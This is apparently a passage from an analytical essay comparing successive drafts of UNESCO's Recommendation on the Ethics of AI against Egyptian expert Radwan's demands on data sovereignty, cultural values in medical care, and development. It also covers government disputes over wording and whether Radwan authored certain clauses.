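Radwan said the experts had also insisted on "things like sovereignty on data and AI systems". The May version did not mention sovereignty, but in September the experts defined "data sovereignty" to mean that states, complying with international law, regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories".

A government might want this power for the reasons Radwan gave about multinationals. If a company collects data in Egypt, trains a system abroad and sells it back, Egypt has little control over the system unless it can set conditions on the data. But strict conditions could keep Egyptian data out of training sets, making imported products suit Egypt even less. Radwan did not discuss this conflict between her two demands.

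The adopted wording is: "International law and national sovereignty must be respected in the use of data." The September draft used "should" instead of "must" and did not include "national", so this is one of the few places where the language became firmer. The adopted text omits the term "data sovereignty" but keeps its definition almost intact: states "can regulate" data generated in or passing through their territories, based on respect for privacy and other human rights. The addition of "can" makes it clearer that states may regulate this data but are not required to.

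The term "data sovereignty" also disappeared from a paragraph on personal data, where the change matters more. In September the experts wanted data oversight that "respects data sovereignty" and balances it with the free flow of information. In the adopted text, oversight instead "keeps individuals in control of their personal data". This replaces the state's claim with the individual's, which is good for anyone whose own government is the main threat to their privacy. The adopted text also adds a reference to Indigenous Peoples' "self-governance of their data", which a group could claim against its own state.

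No version of the text gives states sovereignty over AI systems, the other half of what Radwan mentioned.

The rapporteur recorded no dispute about the sovereignty paragraph, so it is unclear who strengthened it or why. Related passages did cause arguments. In September the experts had wanted regulatory agencies to set up data protection frameworks. Governments agreed on a "multi-stakeholder approach", which includes companies and civil society. Iran asked the rapporteur to note that it understood this term in the sense of the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN summit document that treats internet policy as the sovereign right of states.

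Iran also thought that states, as well as people, should be informed when an algorithm makes a decision, because states are responsible for national security and stability. The adopted text mentions only people. This omission and the refusal to mention domestic legislation on open data suggest that most governments accepted a state's power to regulate data but did not want to extend it much further. The rapporteur did not record Egypt's position.

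### Cultural values and medical decisions

Radwan described "some fear of too much standardisation and too much harmonisation" of values and traditions. She said Egypt and its neighbours tend to be "somewhat conservative societies" in which family values and religious traditions have a very high standing.

Her examples were medical. Societies differ on whether to continue treatment or move a patient to palliative care, whether to isolate patients from their families, and whether to end a patient's life when every treatment has failed. She said this had less to do with the science of AI than with "the social context".

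She did not explain how AI would enter into such decisions, but one way could be through software that recommends treatments. If a hospital bought software trained on data from hospitals where doctors tend to stop treatment early, the software's recommendations would look like medical findings but would partly reflect what those doctors and their patients considered acceptable.

In September, the experts added a policy area on health, including a sentence asking people who work on AI for health care to consider "the importance of a patient's relationships with their family" and with health care staff. Governments kept this sentence unchanged. They also added "always" to a provision that humans should make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Neither provision settles whether the doctor, the patient or the family should have the last word, and the societies Radwan had in mind may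 disagree about that.

The more general passages on culture changed considerably between May 2020 and November 2021.

| Subject | First version, May 2020 | First draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local customs and religious traditions | AI actors show "awareness and respect" for them, consistently with human rights | AI actors act consistently with human rights law, with "awareness and respect" for customs | AI actors act consistently with human rights law, with "full consideration" of customs and "due regard to the precedence" of human rights |
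| Loss of diversity | No such sentence | "Any homogenizing tendency should be monitored and addressed" | No such sentence |
| Countries' own rules | Countries may develop rules "as appropriate to their cultures" | No such sentence | No such sentence |
| What the AI ethics debate may neglect | "cultural and ethical pluralism" | "cultural and ethical pluralism" | "cultural pluralism" |
| Role of global ethical standards | "harmonizing" legal norms | "harmonizing" legal norms | "developing" norms |

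The sentence on "homogenizing" is the closest to Radwan's fear, although its paragraph is about diversity of every kind, including gender. The rapporteur did not record why that sentence was removed. The sentence on countries making their own rules was in the May version that UNESCO published, but the experts themselves removed it.

### The dispute over customs and human rights

In June 2021 Iran and Russia reopened the sentence on customs. Both wanted to delete the wording that gave human rights precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete "local customs and religious traditions". Other delegates found the balance between social diversity and human rights "very delicate" and a good compromise, and the meeting accepted the original text.

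"Original" can't mean the experts' wording here, because the September draft did not mention precedence. Either the Secretariat added that language in early 2021 or governments added it during the negotiations.

The result was mixed for Radwan's side. Customs and religious traditions stayed in the text, but it now calls for "consideration" of them instead of "respect", and human rights take priority if the two conflict.

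That priority makes sense because appeals to culture can weaken individual rights, since the government often decides what the culture requires. A patient in a conservative society may want palliative care, or may not want relatives involved, but could lose that choice if hospital software follows the national custom.

Global Partners Digital had a similar worry about the whole project, though it did not discuss the customs clause. In April 2021, it warned that separate ethical standards could be weaker than human rights law, and that some people saw ethics as "an opportunity to avoid their obligations". In August, it added that states might interpret the text's undefined terms subjectively.

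The drafting history gives some support to this worry. The experts' September draft included sexual orientation and gender identity in its lists of grounds for non-discrimination. The list that governments agreed names neither, though it ends with "any other grounds". The rapporteur did not record the reason, which may not have been cultural. But Russia did object to the term "gender diversity" in a paragraph on AI research, saying that not all countries recognise the concept, and the other states kept the term.

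One could reply that Radwan asked for differences between societies to be "acknowledged", not for customs to override rights, and that she had named respect for privacy and individual rights as part of trustworthiness. Human rights also leave many choices open. For example, one society may usually continue treatment where another usually turns to palliative care, and both may respect the patient's rights. A system that nobody has adapted to local culture is not necessarily neutral, because it may follow the customs of the place where its developers got their data.

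This reply works well when several options are compatible with human rights, which is probably the more common case. When options conflict with human rights, human rights take precedence in principle, but it is still unclear who speaks for a culture. The same problem arises with "quality of life", because the adopted text lets "individuals or groups" define it within the limits of human rights, and an individual and a group may well define it differently.

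### From "harmonizing" to "developing" norms

Governments also argued about harmonisation in the preamble, where it concerned legal norms rather than the values and traditions Radwan was talking about. Some states said that nobody had an international mandate to harmonise legal norms on AI, and that a variety of norms might be useful because it would allow for improvement. In the agreed wording, ethical standards help with "developing" norms instead of harmonising them, and must fully respect international law. Russia still had a reservation because it thought even this was premature before states had adopted any international ethical standards.

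The result fits Radwan's position, but the recorded reasons for it were legal and practical, not cultural. The word that governments removed had come from her own expert group. In May the experts gave ethical standards a "helpful role" in harmonising legal norms, and in September they raised this to a "key role". Radwan may have disagreed with her colleagues about this, or she may have seen no conflict between common legal norms and different traditions. Egypt itself drew largely on an international standard, the OECD's AI principles, for its planned charter on responsible AI.

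Local traditions can also influence a global text by becoming part of it. When the United Kingdom asked about the source of a paragraph on how human beings are interconnected, the rapporteur traced it to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through other people. The idea was in the experts' first version and remained in the adopted text with some rewording. Nothing connects it with Radwan in particular, but it is a more ambitious response to her fear than the customs clause, because it brings an African idea to every country instead of asking for African customs to be considered in Africa.

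### AI for development

Radwan's article for the OECD's AI policy site, *Egypt’s AI strategy is more about development than AI*, describes how the Egyptian government arrived at its position on AI. The government first asked whether it needed an AI strategy at all, and whether it should be more protectionist instead of accepting every technology that "Big Tech" offered. It concluded that embracing AI "wasn't optional", and that Egypt should join the conversation early instead of waiting for others to impose the technology. The strategy's first objective was to use AI for Egypt's development goals, and its second was to foster regional and international cooperation so that discussions of AI would be fair and equal.

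In practice, Egypt worked with foreign companies on its own terms. Radwan described to the Rathenau Instituut a project with Microsoft and the mapping company Esri to predict how much water each agricultural plot in Egypt needs, based on factors such as soil moisture, weather and crop type. Egypt tried to include three parties in every AI project: an Egyptian beneficiary, a technology partner, and a local team that would learn to build and run the system. This arrangement addresses the problem of products that don't suit local needs more directly than anything in the Recommendation does.

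UNESCO's text covered development from the beginning. In the May version, states were to encourage the ethical use of AI in fields such as health care, agriculture and water management. The September version replaced this with more of a safeguard, a duty to ensure that AI in these fields follows the Recommendation's values and principles.

The adopted text has many clauses on low- and middle-income countries. States should help these countries take part in international discussions of AI governance, for example with funding and easier travel. States should also contribute expertise, money, data and infrastructure to cooperation on AI for development, and support research networks that scientists from these countries can lead as well as join. Companies should give researchers in these countries better access to data. None of these clauses commits a state to a particular sum or deadline.

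Governments weakened some development provisions and strengthened others. The September draft gave the most technologically advanced countries an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced, which the adopted text reduced to a "responsibility". Governments also deleted the provision for an international legal framework, which would have paid special attention to poorer countries. But they added a statement to the preamble that all countries can benefit from AI, and expanded the promise to leave "no one" behind to "no country and no one".

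### The right to development

The main dispute was whether to recognise a right to development. Iran and other states said an explicit mention was very important, particularly for developing countries, because development was already recognised as a human right and AI directly affects it. Delegates also disagreed about where to put the mention.

The compromise had three parts, all in the preamble. Delegates added "development" to a list of the Recommendation's concerns, alongside social and economic justice. They also added it to the statement that addressing ethical risks "should not hamper innovation and development". Finally, they added the UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development to the documents that the Recommendation notes.

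The phrase "right to development" appears in the Recommendation only in the title of another document. Supporters of the right can cite this mention, but it does not commit UNESCO's members to the right in connection with AI. The addition to the sentence on innovation could even help a government that wants to avoid ethical rules argue that they hamper development.

Iran had less success on the issue of unilateral coercive measures, such as sanctions that one state imposes on another. It argued that these measures harm development and hinder AI cooperation in the countries affected. A few states supported it, but most thought the issue was outside UNESCO's mandate. Iran got the words "including through multilateralism" into a paragraph on global cooperation.

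The rapporteur did not name Egypt among the supporters of either demand. Radwan's argument also differed from Iran's. In the interview and the article, she discussed projects, skills and partnerships but did not mention a right to development.

### Similar wording and authorship

Radwan's writing most closely resembles UNESCO's text on how to help workers whose jobs are at risk from AI, a subject she did not list among her demands. In her OECD article, she discusses how organisations can help "at-risk employees", recommends "creative ideas and solutions", and warns against leaving behind people who cannot learn new skills. Her example is a large telecom operator that redesigned jobs instead of laying off a department whose work AI had taken over. In the May 2020 version of UNESCO's text, the experts called for a fair transition for "at-risk employees", "creative ways of retaining employees",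 and a safety net for those who "cannot be retrained".

The resemblance makes Radwan a plausible contributor to that paragraph, but it doesn't show that she wrote it. Her article probably came after the group's draft, as it refers to a charter due in spring 2021, so she may have picked up the ideas from the draft. The article and the draft may also both have drawn on common language about automation and jobs.

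Other details are evidence against an Egyptian origin. In the May version, the experts named Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Central Asia as regions with low- and middle-income countries, but not the Arab region. In September they replaced these regions with least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Egypt belongs to none of those groups. It benefits from the broader references to low- and middle-income countries, but someone drafting mainly for Egypt is unlikely to have chosen this emphasis.

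For phrases the expert group did write, the working groups' drafts would be much better evidence of authorship than a resemblance to something Radwan said elsewhere.
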